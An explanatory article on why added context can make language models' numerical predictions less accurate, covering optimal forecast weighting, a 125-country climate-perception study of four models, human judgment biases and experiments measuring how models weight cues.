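# Overweighting of supplied information by language models: why added context can make numerical predictions less accurate

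## What does it mean to give a piece of information too much weight?

A forecaster overweights a relevant fact when they change their estimate of an unknown number more than the fact's connection with that number justifies. Psychologists documented this error in people decades ago. People now ask large language models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for forecasts, survey estimates and other numbers, which raises the question of whether the models make the same error.

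A language model draws on two sources of information. The first is its billions of internal settings, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well, and which end up holding a good deal of knowledge about the world. The second is the prompt, the text that a user (or software working for the user) gives the model along with the question. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) treats the two as alternative places to hold the same information, and proves that a longer prompt can reduce how much the settings must hold for a given level of accuracy.

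Suppose someone asks a model what share of a town's residents will vote in the next election. The true share is the target. The number that the model gives from the bare question is its own estimate. If the user pastes in a poll, the poll is supplied information, and its weight is how far the prediction moves when the poll figure changes, relative to the size of that change. A poll figure 10 points higher that raises the prediction by 5 points has a weight of 0.5. (Engineers also call a model's internal settings "weights", which is an unrelated use of the word.)

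A common measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predictions and true values, whether the predictions are too high or too low. For example, three predictions that are 10 too high, 10 too low and 4 too high have an MAE of 8. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used MAE as their main measure in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries in which the same added figure made two models more accurate and two less accurate.

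That last result should seem odd, because an ideal forecaster can ignore a useless fact, so extra information should do no harm on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, showing that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The guarantee holds only on average, so a true and relevant fact can still mislead in a single case, as when a reliable poll is taken during an unusual week.

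The theorem also holds only under certain conditions. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the decision-maker's acts must not change the probabilities of the states of the world, the decision-maker must stick to consistent plans over time, and the starting probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. For language models, the most important condition is the freedom to ignore the information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for a cautious decision-maker who works with a range of probabilities and has to act on the information. Nothing about how a language model works guarantees that it can keep a figure in the prompt from affecting its answer. So if accurate, relevant facts make a model's predictions worse over many cases, a more likely explanation than bad luck is that the model combines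 those facts badly with the information it already had.

### How much weight is too much

The simplest description of such a combination is a weighted average:

prediction = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × supplied figure

The model ignores the supplied figure at w = 0 and copies it at w = 1. Let A be the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the target) of the model's own estimate, and B that of the supplied figure. B includes any offset (a constant difference between the figure and the target). We assume that the model's own estimate is right on average and that its errors are unrelated to the errors in the figure.

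The error of the prediction is then (1 − w) times the own estimate's error plus w times the figure's error. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, the product of the two errors, which averages out to zero under the assumptions just made. What remains is

mean squared error = (1 − w)²A + w²B

To find the best weight, set the derivative with respect to w to zero: −2(1 − w)A + 2wB = 0, which gives

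w* = A / (A + B)

The supplied figure makes predictions worse only when its weight is more than twice the best weight, w*. Leaving the figure out gives an error of A, so using it does harm when (1 − w)²A + w²B > A, which simplifies to w > 2A / (A + B) = 2w*.

Showing that a model overweights a figure therefore doesn't show that the figure made its forecast worse. A model can give a figure one and a half times the best weight and still be more accurate than it was without the figure. If the figure is more accurate than the model's own estimate, w* is above one half and the harm threshold is above 1, so even copying the figure outright is an improvement. Splitting the difference (w = 0.5) does harm only if B is more than three times A. The threshold also falls as the model's own estimate gets better, so a well-informed forecaster has less room for error in weighting a weak figure.

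*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of work on merging forecasts, traces this arithmetic to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 proposed weighting forecasts in inverse proportion to their past squared errors. For two forecasts, that rule is the formula for w*. The review also reports that plain averages are surprisingly hard to beat in practice, partly because A and B have to be estimated, which introduces errors into the weights.

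The assumption that the two errors are unrelated is the weakest one when the forecaster is a language model, because its training text may have contained the same polls or articles based on them. If C is the average product of the two errors, the best weight becomes (A − C) / (A + B − 2C). The harm threshold is still twice the best weight, as long as the best weight is positive. But when the supplied figure is less accurate than the model's own estimate, overlapping errors (a positive C) lower both the best weight and the threshold.

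A weighted average also only summarizes how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, though it seems to do this decently for most models. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) took a related formula, a Bayesian observer that combines prior knowledge with evidence, and fitted it to predictions models made after seeing a few examples that contradicted their prior knowledge. It then used the fitted formula to predict how much weight the models would still give their prior knowledge after 8 to 20 such examples. Predicted and observed weights correlated at 0.87 or better for four models, but the correlation was −0.80 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the approach can fail badly.

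### An example with numbers

In the town election example, with invented figures, the model's own estimates of turnout have a typical error of 10 points, so A = 100. Typical error here means the square root of the mean squared error, which is at least as large as the MAE because squaring gives big misses more weight. The poll measures how many residents intend to vote, and many more people intend to vote than actually vote. Its typical error as an estimate of turnout is 30 points, so B = 900.

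The best weight for the poll is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, which only reduces the typical error from 10 to 9.5. At a weight of 0.2, the typical error is back to 10. At 0.5, which might seem to many people like a sensible compromise, it is 15.8.

Now suppose nearly all of the poll's error is a constant offset, so that it runs about 29.6 points too high in every town, with a random scatter of only 5 points (29.6² + 5² is roughly 900). Anyone who knows the offset can subtract it. B then falls to 25, the best weight rises to 0.8, and the typical error at that weight is about 4.5.

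| Weight on the poll | Typical error, raw poll | Typical error, offset subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 24.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

The poll was a good source throughout, but a weight of 0.5 is five times too high for its raw figure and too low for its corrected one. In Bates and Granger's procedure, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes it, the forecaster also checks each forecast for bias and corrects it before giving more weight to the one with the smaller errors.

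### Two faults that look alike

The example makes it possible to separate two mistakes that both go by the name of overweighting.

One way to give a figure too much weight is to respond to it too strongly. The figure measures the right thing, but noisily, and the model adjusts its predictions as though it were precise. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gives a real example, in which models recommend how much of a person's savings to hold in stocks after reading that person's answer to a question about risk. Only 0.47 of the variation in such answers reflects a stable attitude, and the other facts in the person's profile already account for 0.21. The share of the remaining variation that carries real information is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.33, so a one-step change in the answer should shift the estimate of the person's attitude by a third of a step. Seven models kept between 0.77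 and 1.00 of their full response, meaning the response they would give to a perfectly known attitude. (The comparison assumes that a model's advice under explicit instructions shows what that full response would be.) Shrinking the response corrects this error.

The other mistake is to treat a related figure as if it were the target, such as treating the share of people who intend to vote as the share who will. In the invented example, if intention to vote is 10 points higher in one town than in another, turnout is almost 10 points higher too, provided that towns differ by much more than the poll's 5 points of scatter. A model that moved its prediction by 10 points would therefore be responding at about the right rate, but its predictions would still be 30 points too high everywhere. Shrinking the response limits this error but discards most of the poll's useful information, while subtracting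 the 30-point offset keeps that information.

An experimenter can tell the two mistakes apart by measuring them separately. To measure steepness, the experimenter changes only the supplied figure in the prompt and records how far the prediction moves. The average error, with signs kept so that errors in opposite directions cancel, shows whether the predictions are too high or too low on average. A model can make both mistakes at once, and they need different fixes.

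Overweighting means giving genuine information too much weight, which is a different problem from being misled by false information. A fabricated poll would mislead even a perfectly rational forecaster who had no reason to doubt it.

Distraction by irrelevant text also differs from overweighting, because it can make a prediction worse without pulling it towards the added material. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, describe an experiment in which 59 graduate students of social work judged how likely various clients were to be child abusers. Adding irrelevant facts, such as a client's birthplace, weakened the effect of the relevant ones. Psychologists call this dilution, and it leaves the good evidence with too little weight. A large amount of context may have a similar effect on language models. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that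 richer context improved predictions of people's beliefs overall, but that performance mostly declined once the prompt held more than 50 of a person's other beliefs. Anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand, is a borderline case, since the number may be uninformative and deserve no weight.

### Checking the spread of predictions

Researchers often have a list of predictions and outcomes but can't rerun the model with altered prompts. They can then use the calibration slope, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the true values plotted against the predictions. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are more spread out than the available information justifies. *Perioperative risk scores* gives a simple medical example in which a model assigns one group of patients a risk near 100% when 75% of them have the event, and another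 group a risk near 0% when 25% do. The predictions differ by about 100 points and the outcomes by 50, so the slope is about 0.5.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, pair the slope with an intercept that measures constant error. Their example is a model for diagnosing obstructed coronary arteries, which other researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too extreme. The intercept was −1.04 (the ideal is 0, and negative values mean overestimation), so the risks were also too high in general. A good slope cannot rule out constant error, because adding 30 points to every turnout forecast would not change the slope of the fitted line. Overweighting is also not the only possible cause of a poor slope. Van Calster and colleagues list others, including measurement error and models too complex for their data.

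The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of events that either happen or don't. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If five events each have a forecast of 80% and four of them happen, the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Forecasts of 95% for the same events would score 0.18, because the one miss is penalized so heavily, and forecasts of 50% would score 0.25. Since the Brier score is a mean squared error, the same arithmetic of weights applies, except that chance in the outcomes adds some error that no weighting can remove.

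### The same errors in people

A base rate is how often a given kind of event happens in general. People tend to ignore it once they learn something about a particular case. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment with short personality sketches of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. Without a sketch, participants put the chance that a person was an engineer at 0.7 if the group was 70% engineers and at 0.3 if it was 30%. When given a sketch written to reveal nothing about the person's profession, they ignored the base rate and said 0.5 in both conditions.

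Another study in the same paper is closer to numerical forecasting. Some participants rated the quality of a student-teacher's practice lesson from a written description. Others predicted how good that teacher would be five years later. Both groups answered in percentiles, and their answers were identical. The forecasters had in effect rated the lesson instead of predicting the teacher's later performance, so their predictions were far too extreme for so little evidence.

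More information also tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted 40 past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse. Their average accuracy stayed flat while their confidence rose. Three of the eight got worse, two got better and three stayed the same, a split similar to the one among language models in the 125-country study. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as information increased. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) found that people who predicted basketball games from the teams'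 win records and half-time scores did worse when they also learned the teams' names. They relied less on the statistics, partly because they preferred familiar teams. Fans betting real money earned less when they knew the names, but still believed that the names helped.

People also make the opposite mistake and give information too little weight. When participants see coloured balls drawn from an urn and have to judge which mixture it holds, their odds are far less extreme than the draws justify. Tversky and Kahneman mention this pattern by its usual name, conservatism. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) notes that textbooks often group conservatism with base-rate neglect even though the two are opposite errors, and that at least one critic, Koehler, has disputed since 1996 that base-rate neglect is universal.

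## What happened when models were told how many people would pay for climate action?

In all 125 countries surveyed, people underestimated how many of their compatriots would pay to fight global warming. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, which reached 129,902 people. Interviewers first asked whether respondents would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, then how many out of 100 other people in their country would do so. In Argentina, 62.2% of people said they would pay, but the average guess was that 38.1% of others would. The gap was widest in Guinea (83.6% against 39.3%) and narrowest in Egypt (30.5% against 27.4%).

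In a study posted in January 2026, Powdthavee and Geiger asked language models to predict the average guess in each country (the target). The most important piece of supplied information is the share of people who would really pay (willingness). Willingness is a good clue to the target, since the two have a correlation of 0.73 across countries. But used directly as an estimate of the target, it is 28.7 points too high on average. Its typical error is about 30 points, which happens to match that of the invented poll in the turnout example.

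### Eight versions of the question

Powdthavee and Geiger tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered eight versions of the question for each country, or 1,000 questions per model. The researchers had registered this part of the design in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

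The first version, or stage, gave only the country's name. The next four each added one kind of information to the name: demographic averages (age, education and religiosity), economic figures (such as income per person and the share going to the richest 1%), the average temperature, or willingness. The last three combined these kinds of information, and the eighth included everything.

For Argentina, the full prompt gave an average age of 42.1, income per person of $29,484, an average temperature of 15.3°C and several other facts. It also stated that 62.2% of people would pay 1% of their income and another 14.3% would pay a smaller amount. It then quoted the survey's questions and asked for the average guess as a single number between 0 and 100. It ended with a reminder to estimate people's beliefs about others' willingness, not the willingness itself, which the prompt had already supplied.

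| Model | Error, country name only | Error, name and willingness | Error, full prompt | Average gap implied by full-prompt answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.56 | 5.35 | 4.60 | 27.3 |
| Llama | 8.12 | 5.35 | 7.00 | 24.0 |
| GPT | 8.99 | 13.82 | 13.23 | 15.4 |
| Gemini | 13.0 | 14.89 | 14.77 | 14.2 |

The errors are mean absolute errors in percentage points. The full-prompt errors come from repeated random samples of a fifth of the countries, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the other two columns. The true average gap is 28.7.

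Telling the models how many people would pay for climate action made Claude and Llama more accurate and GPT and Gemini less accurate. The evidence that GPT got worse is strong, because its error rose by nearly 5 points and its 95% confidence intervals with and without the figure are far apart (these intervals are the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well). Gemini's error rose by 1.9 points and its intervals overlap, so it is less certain that Gemini got worse. Gemini was already the least accurate of the four without the figure.

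### How good is an error of 5 points?

For comparison, Powdthavee and Geiger fitted two kinds of regression, formulas that predict the average guess as a weighted sum of the country figures. They fitted each formula to 80% of the countries and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, had an average error of 4.79. Lasso, a variant that shrinks or drops weak predictors, had an average error of 4.66. Claude's error of 4.60 was about the same, even though the regressions were fitted to the actual average guesses from about 95 countries and Claude received none.

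That is a respectable result, but the country averages that Andre and colleagues published can be used to check how well simpler rules would do. The errors below are calculated from those averages.

| Rule for predicting the average guess | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Copy the willingness figure | 28.9 |
| Subtract 28.9 from the willingness figure | 7.0 |
| Answer 41 for every country | 5.4 |
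| Answer 11 + 0.43 × willingness | 4.0 |

(The average gap is 28.9 here and 28.7 in the study, presumably because of small differences in the data.) All the rules except the first use constants fitted to the survey's results, so applying them requires some knowledge of those results, but they are still useful for comparison. When given the country's name and willingness figure, Claude and Llama were about as accurate as a forecaster who knew the average guess across countries and predicted it for every country.

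The study's abstract highlights a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's implied gaps and the true gaps, which is also less impressive than it looks. Both gaps are calculated from the same willingness figure, which was in the prompt, so they would correlate even if the model's answers contained no information. A model that gave the same answer for every country, whatever that answer was, would produce a correlation of about 0.82.

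Claude mainly succeeded at getting the general level right, which the other models did less well or not at all. Going by the gaps in the first table, Claude's answers in the full-prompt condition were only 1.4 points too high on average.

The table of rules also shows that the gap between willingness and the average guess grows as willingness rises. In the survey, each extra point of willingness goes with only 0.43 of a point in the average guess. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports a similar pattern in surveys by Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the US, who tended to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. In one of the surveys, 37% of participants said they would donate to an environmental charity and 4% did, while the average guesses were 34% and 23%. Because guesses tend towards the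 middle of the scale, a forecaster who subtracts a constant amount from the willingness figure will be too low where willingness is low and too high where it is high, even if the amount is right on average.

### Removing and altering the figure

To find out how the models used each input, Powdthavee and Geiger removed one block of facts at a time from the full prompt. They had not registered these ablations in advance. Claude's error stayed between 5.07 and 5.28 when they removed demographics, economics, religion or temperature. Removing willingness raised Claude's error by 1.50 points and Llama's by 2.20. Both models evidently relied on willingness and made more accurate predictions with it.

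The results for the weaker models are harder to interpret. GPT's errors ranged from 11.86 to 15.85 across the ablations, and Gemini's from 14.31 to 18.80. In their discussion, the researchers say that removing willingness raises the error by 1 to 5 points, and they don't limit this claim to Claude and Llama. If it also applies to GPT, it seems to contradict the staged results, in which adding willingness made GPT's predictions worse.

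The willingness figure could hurt GPT's estimates in one test and help them in the other because the tests start from different prompts. The staged test adds the figure to a bare country name, from which GPT did fairly well, so the figure could pull it away from a decent estimate. The ablation removes the figure from a prompt that still contains age, religion, GDP and other facts. The staged results suggest that such facts also raised the weaker models' errors, and the willingness figure could reduce the error they cause. Whether a fact helps therefore depends partly on what else is in the prompt. GPT's error was lower with the country name alone (8.99) than in any of the ablations.

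The researchers also tested the models with altered data. When they changed the willingness figures, the error rose by 5.30 points for GPT, 3.81 for Gemini, 1.58 for Llama and 0.80 for Claude, though Claude's rise could easily be chance. In two other tests, they changed GDP or labelled a country's data with another country's name, and errors changed by less than 1 point. They conclude that the models reason from the supplied figures rather than retrieve stored facts about each country.

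This test could have directly measured how much weight the models gave to willingness, but the study reports how much the errors changed, not how far the predictions moved. These can differ greatly. For example, if GPT's predictions fell by 31 points, from 13 points too high to 18 points too low, its mean absolute error would rise by only 5 points.

The study also describes the alteration in three ways. In the main text, high and low values were reversed, while in a figure caption, they were randomized across countries. In the methods section, countries where at most half the people were willing received a figure of 75%, and the others received 15%. Based on the published averages, the procedure in the methods section would have cut the figure for 114 countries from about 72% to 15%. A model that adjusted its answers at the true rate of 0.43 points per point of change would have lowered them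 by about 25 points in those countries and made very large errors, but Claude's error rose by less than 1 point. Either Claude barely responded to the altered figure, which is hard to reconcile with the ablations, or the researchers changed the figures less drastically than the methods section implies.

### Did GPT and Gemini overweight the figure?

Powdthavee and Geiger say the models split because GPT and Gemini "overweight" willingness. As evidence, they regressed the real average guesses on all the country figures, then did the same with each model's predictions. The coefficient on willingness was 0.79 for the real guesses, 0.79 for Claude and 0.84 for Llama, but 0.96 for GPT and 0.95 for Gemini. GPT and Gemini therefore appear to have given willingness about a fifth more weight than it deserves.

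The coefficients don't support that conclusion, because they appear to be standardised. A standardised coefficient expresses the input and the output in units of their own standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Several signs point to this. The constant in every regression is zero, and coefficients for GDP in dollars and for an index that runs from 0 to 1 are of similar size. The real slope in ordinary points is also far below 0.79, at about 0.43 when willingness is the only predictor. A standardised coefficient is the ordinary slope multiplied by the spread of the input and divided by the spread of the output:

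standardised coefficient = slope × (spread of willingness / spread of output)

The problem is the spread of the output. Real guesses differ between countries for many reasons that the inputs in the prompt don't capture. The regression on the real guesses explains 59.1% of their variation (R² = 0.591), and the rest is noise to a forecaster.

An ideal predictor that applied the real regression formula exactly would give answers containing the explained part of the variation and none of the noise, so their spread would be √0.591, or 0.769, times that of the real guesses. Its slope would be the true one, but dividing that slope by the smaller spread would give a standardised coefficient of 0.788 / 0.769 = 1.03. This is higher than GPT's or Gemini's coefficient, so by the study's reasoning the ideal predictor would overweight the most.

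Dividing each coefficient by the square root of its own R² makes the comparison fairer. The results are nearly equal, at 1.03 for reality, 1.03 for Claude, 1.05 for Llama, 1.06 for GPT and 1.01 for Gemini. The original coefficients differ mainly because the country figures account for more of the variation in GPT's and Gemini's answers (83% and 88%) than in Claude's and Llama's (59% and 64%). Claude's original coefficient almost exactly matched the real one because its answers contained about as much unexplained variation as the real guesses, so the match is no evidence that Claude weighted willingness correctly.

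### A constant error of 13 or 14 points

The average gaps in the study suggest a different reading. The following figures are again calculations from its published numbers.

With the full prompt, GPT's answers imply an average gap of 15.4 points where the true one is 28.7. They are therefore 13.3 points too high on average. GPT's mean absolute error was 13.2. Gemini's answers imply a gap of 14.2, which makes them 14.5 points too high, and its error was 14.8. A mean absolute error can only be this close to the average signed error if nearly all the errors have the same sign. So GPT and Gemini gave answers that were too high almost everywhere, and the constant part of the error is nearly as large as the whole. (The average gap and the error come from slightly different sets of countries, which is why GPT's first number can exceed its second.)

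Both models predicted that people underestimate how many others would pay, but by only about half the actual amount. An answer 15.4 points below willingness would be 46.8 for Argentina, which is 8.7 points too high, and 68.2 for Guinea, which is 28.9 points too high.

If each model's average were exactly right, the remaining errors would be about 5.1 points for Claude, 5.5 for Llama, 5.6 for GPT and 7.4 for Gemini. These are rough estimates from the published correlations and intervals, and they assume that the errors are roughly bell-shaped. The difference between the models that the willingness figures helped and the ones they harmed therefore lies mostly in how far off the models' averages were. GPT's estimates distinguished countries with large gaps from those with small ones almost as well as Llama's did. Gemini's were much worse at this, and its implied gaps barely correlated with the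 true ones, at 0.15.

The models' predictions still rose somewhat too steeply with willingness. The implied gap is willingness minus the prediction, so if a prediction moves by b points for each point of willingness, the gap moves by 1 − b. Willingness has a standard deviation of about 12.5 points across countries, so at the correct slope of 0.43, the implied gaps should have a standard deviation of at least 0.57 × 12.5, or about 7 points. The study's confidence intervals imply only 5.9 for GPT and 4.6 for Gemini. The gaps varied too little because the slopes were too steep. Given how much of the models' answers the country figures explain, the slopes must have been at least 0.6 for GPT and 0.75 for Gemini.

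These slopes only approximate the weights, because they come from comparing countries that differ in more than willingness to pay. They still suggest that Powdthavee and Geiger were right about the direction of the fault, although their own coefficients can't show it.

The constant error and the steepness may also have a single cause. If a model's own estimates are right on average and it gives the raw willingness figure a weight of one half, the weighted average from the first section puts its answers 14 points too high, which is about what happened. That result fits a model that treats willingness partly as if it were the target, but also one that responds sensibly to willingness and estimates the gap at 15 points. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require each model's average answer when given only the country name, and how far its predictions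 moved when the researchers altered the willingness figure.

### Other reasons for the results

The instructions may have caused some of the trouble. With every question, Powdthavee and Geiger told the models to base their estimates "ONLY on the information provided in this specific prompt", to ignore any statistics they remembered about climate opinions, and to rely on general reasoning about how people form beliefs about others. They wanted to prevent the models from reciting the survey. But to correct the willingness figure, a forecaster needs to know how large such gaps usually are. A model that strictly obeyed the instructions could not have used remembered statistics about this, and would have had to guess the size of the gap from first principles.

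The experiment therefore measures how models use a figure when they are told to rely on the information in the prompt. They might weigh the figure differently in response to an ordinary user's prompt. The instruction also lists pluralistic ignorance, the technical name for this kind of misperception, among the topics to forget, which may have given some models a hint that people's guesses would be too low.

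The models may have seen the answers in training. Powdthavee and Geiger consider this unlikely because, they say, the national gaps are available only in a figure and on an interactive website, but Andre and colleagues' supplement lists both numbers for all 125 countries as plain text, to one decimal place. By March 2024 the numbers were also in a chart in Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024), and the article's text gives the worldwide averages of 69% and 43%.

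The study is inconsistent about which models could have had the survey in their training data. One passage states that GPT, Claude and Llama were all trained after the survey's release. Another gives October 2023, before the release, as the end of GPT's training data, and July 2024 or later for the other three models.

Word-for-word recall does not plausibly explain the results, because a model that had memorized the table would not miss by 7 or 8 points when given a country's name. Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model that had memorized only the headline averages could subtract roughly the right amount from willingness and get the overall level right without information about particular countries. That would fit the results for Claude and Llama, whose training data end after the survey came out, and for GPT, whose data end before. It does not fit Gemini, which has the most recent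 training data and the largest errors.

All four models were more accurate in countries with higher incomes and more internet use, and the constant error may help explain why. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute the pattern to training text, which covers rich countries better. That may well be part of the reason, but Andre and colleagues also found that the true gap is smaller in richer countries. A model that always subtracts too little will make smaller errors where there is less to subtract, even if its training text covers every country equally well. Gemini, which subtracted the least, also showed the steepest improvement with income.

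A further test covered 24 questions about US climate policy, such as a carbon tax or a requirement for 100% renewable electricity by 2035. Americans also underestimate each other's support for such policies. Our World in Data cites a study in which 66% to 80% supported various policies, but people estimated that only 37% to 43% did. Llama's average error on the 24 questions was 3.71 points, Claude's was 8.30 and GPT's was 17.02. Gemini gave no predictions, probably because of a content filter.

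The models thus ranked in roughly the same order on new questions, but the test reveals little about overweighting. The study's supplement lists the parts of these prompts, and the actual level of support is not among them. If the prompts did leave it out, GPT was 17 points off with no supplied figure to influence its answer. A tendency to follow supplied numbers would then not fully explain its errors about other people's beliefs. This favours the second of the two accounts above, in which GPT overestimates how accurately people judge each other.

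When Powdthavee and Geiger presented the same facts in the prompt as bullet points instead of sentences, errors were higher throughout, although willingness remained the most important input for Claude and Gemini.

### Newer models

The experiment tested only one model from each family, which is too few to draw conclusions about the families. Three of the four, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small, cheap versions, and all four are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

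*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the most closely related later study. It tested how accurately newer models describe countries when given no figures. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. The study compared their answers with survey averages on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

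All four models still had a constant error, giving answers that were too low by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. This error accounted for 0.64 points of GPT-5.4's mean absolute error of 0.93. The models also underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and within each situation their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. Eriksson and colleagues could not determine whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to express it. In either case, the models' own estimates are weak enough that a supplied figure could improve them considerably.

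Another study bears on the test in which swapping country names hardly changed the errors. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ten survey answers from an anonymous person and asked them to predict others. Some prompts also named the country where the interview took place. This improved the forecasts of all five models, lowering the Brier score by 0.040 on average. (Their version of the score adds up the errors for every answer option and runs from 0 to 2.)

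Other prompts named a country drawn at random. The forecasts still moved towards that country's typical answers, by about 21% of the difference between that country and the average of the six in the study. The movement was the same to three decimal places when the prompt said that the country had been picked at random and had no connection with the person. Naming a random country did not clearly make the forecasts worse in the main set of 72 people, but it clearly did, by about 0.01, in a second set of 504. A misleading input can therefore shift a model's answers noticeably while barely changing the average error, so the small changes in error after Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the country names don't establish that the names had no effect on the models' answers.

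## How closely do models weight inputs when the right weight is known?

Researchers can only estimate the ideal weight for the willingness figure in the climate survey, so any judgment of how well models weight it is uncertain. An artificial task avoids this problem because the experimenters generate the data and decide how strongly each input predicts the outcome. They can then compare the weight each input should get with how far it moves a model's answer. They don't have to infer overweighting from a loss of accuracy, which may not occur unless a weight is more than twice the best one.

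*Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes the lens model, which goes back to work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in 1952. The model represents a judgment as a weighted sum of visible cues, so the weights can be compared with how well each cue actually predicts the outcome. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found that human judges' weights often don't match the cues' predictive value. People do better in perception. When cues from different senses conflict, people weight each one by its reliability, often in nearly ideal proportions, as *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) notes.

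Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine language models a test modelled on those perception experiments. The models estimated quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths from text, an image or both. The ideal weights come from the same formula as w* in the first section, with the spread of a model's text-only and image-only answers in place of A and B. Adding a second cue did not reliably improve the estimates. Llama 4 Maverick did best with both cues on every task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved on two of three. GPT-5 mini was nearly perfect with text alone, so the image should have received almost no weight, but the model combined the two inefficiently.

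### A choice between two patients

*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash can recognize that an input is worthless.

Each prompt described two simulated patients and asked which one to treat first. In the main version, each patient had twelve numeric fields with medical-sounding names. Eight always helped predict the patient's true risk. The other four depended partly on a group label, which stood for something like race and never appeared in the prompt. Wu and Xiao set how much these four fields added to the risk, from nothing to about a third of its variation. The prompt also listed 80 earlier patients with their risk scores, so that a model could work out which fields mattered.

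To measure how much a model used the four group-linked fields, the researchers changed only those values for one patient, to what they would have been if the same patient were in the other group. Reliance is how much more often the model chose that patient with one set of values than with the other, averaged over 99 pairs and both orders of presentation. If a model chooses the patient 60% of the time with one set of values and 40% with the other, its reliance is 20 percentage points.

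They compared each model's reliance with two benchmarks, one of which is the true rule that generated the risks. When the group-linked fields add nothing to the risk, a decision-maker who knows the rule has zero reliance on them. But 80 noisy examples do not fully reveal the rule, so even a perfect reader of the prompt could depart from it.

The other yardstick, a reference learner, deals with this problem. It is a statistical method that receives the same examples as the model, so it shows how much weight those examples support. Wu and Xiao used a Bayesian linear regression, which starts by assuming that each field's weight is near zero and moves the weights as far as the examples justify.

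The regression is designed for risk that is a weighted sum of the fields, and the researchers gave it the amount of noise in the scores, whereas a language model has to infer both. A model might also reasonably treat any number in a triage record as relevant at first, although 80 examples should mostly override that assumption. Small gaps between a model and the regression are therefore weak evidence about the model's judgment.

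The models relied on worthless fields far more than the regression did. With 80 examples, the regression's reliance was zero, while the models' reliance was 21 points for Sonnet, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT. Wu and Xiao repeated the test with DeepSeek and Qwen on two more simulated populations and again found clear reliance on worthless fields.

The evidence is weakest for DeepSeek. It often chose a different patient when the researchers reversed the order of the two descriptions, so position decided many of its answers. Counting only the pairs where it answered consistently lowers its reliance with examples from 24 points to 3. Those pairs probably include fewer close calls, though, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

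### When the worthless fields become useful

Wu and Xiao then raised the predictive value of the same four fields in steps, creating new examples each time but keeping the 99 pairs of patients. A good learner should use the fields more as they become more informative. The table gives reliance on the fields in percentage points.

| Value of the group-linked fields | True rule | Regression | Sonnet | DeepSeek | Qwen | GPT |
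|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| Medium | 17 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| High | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

The models barely adjusted their reliance. The researchers fitted a line to each model's reliance plotted against the regression's. A slope of 1 means the model adjusted as much as the regression did, and 0 means it did not adjust. The average slope was 0.05. When they ran GPT twice more, the slope was 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53), so GPT may adjust a little.

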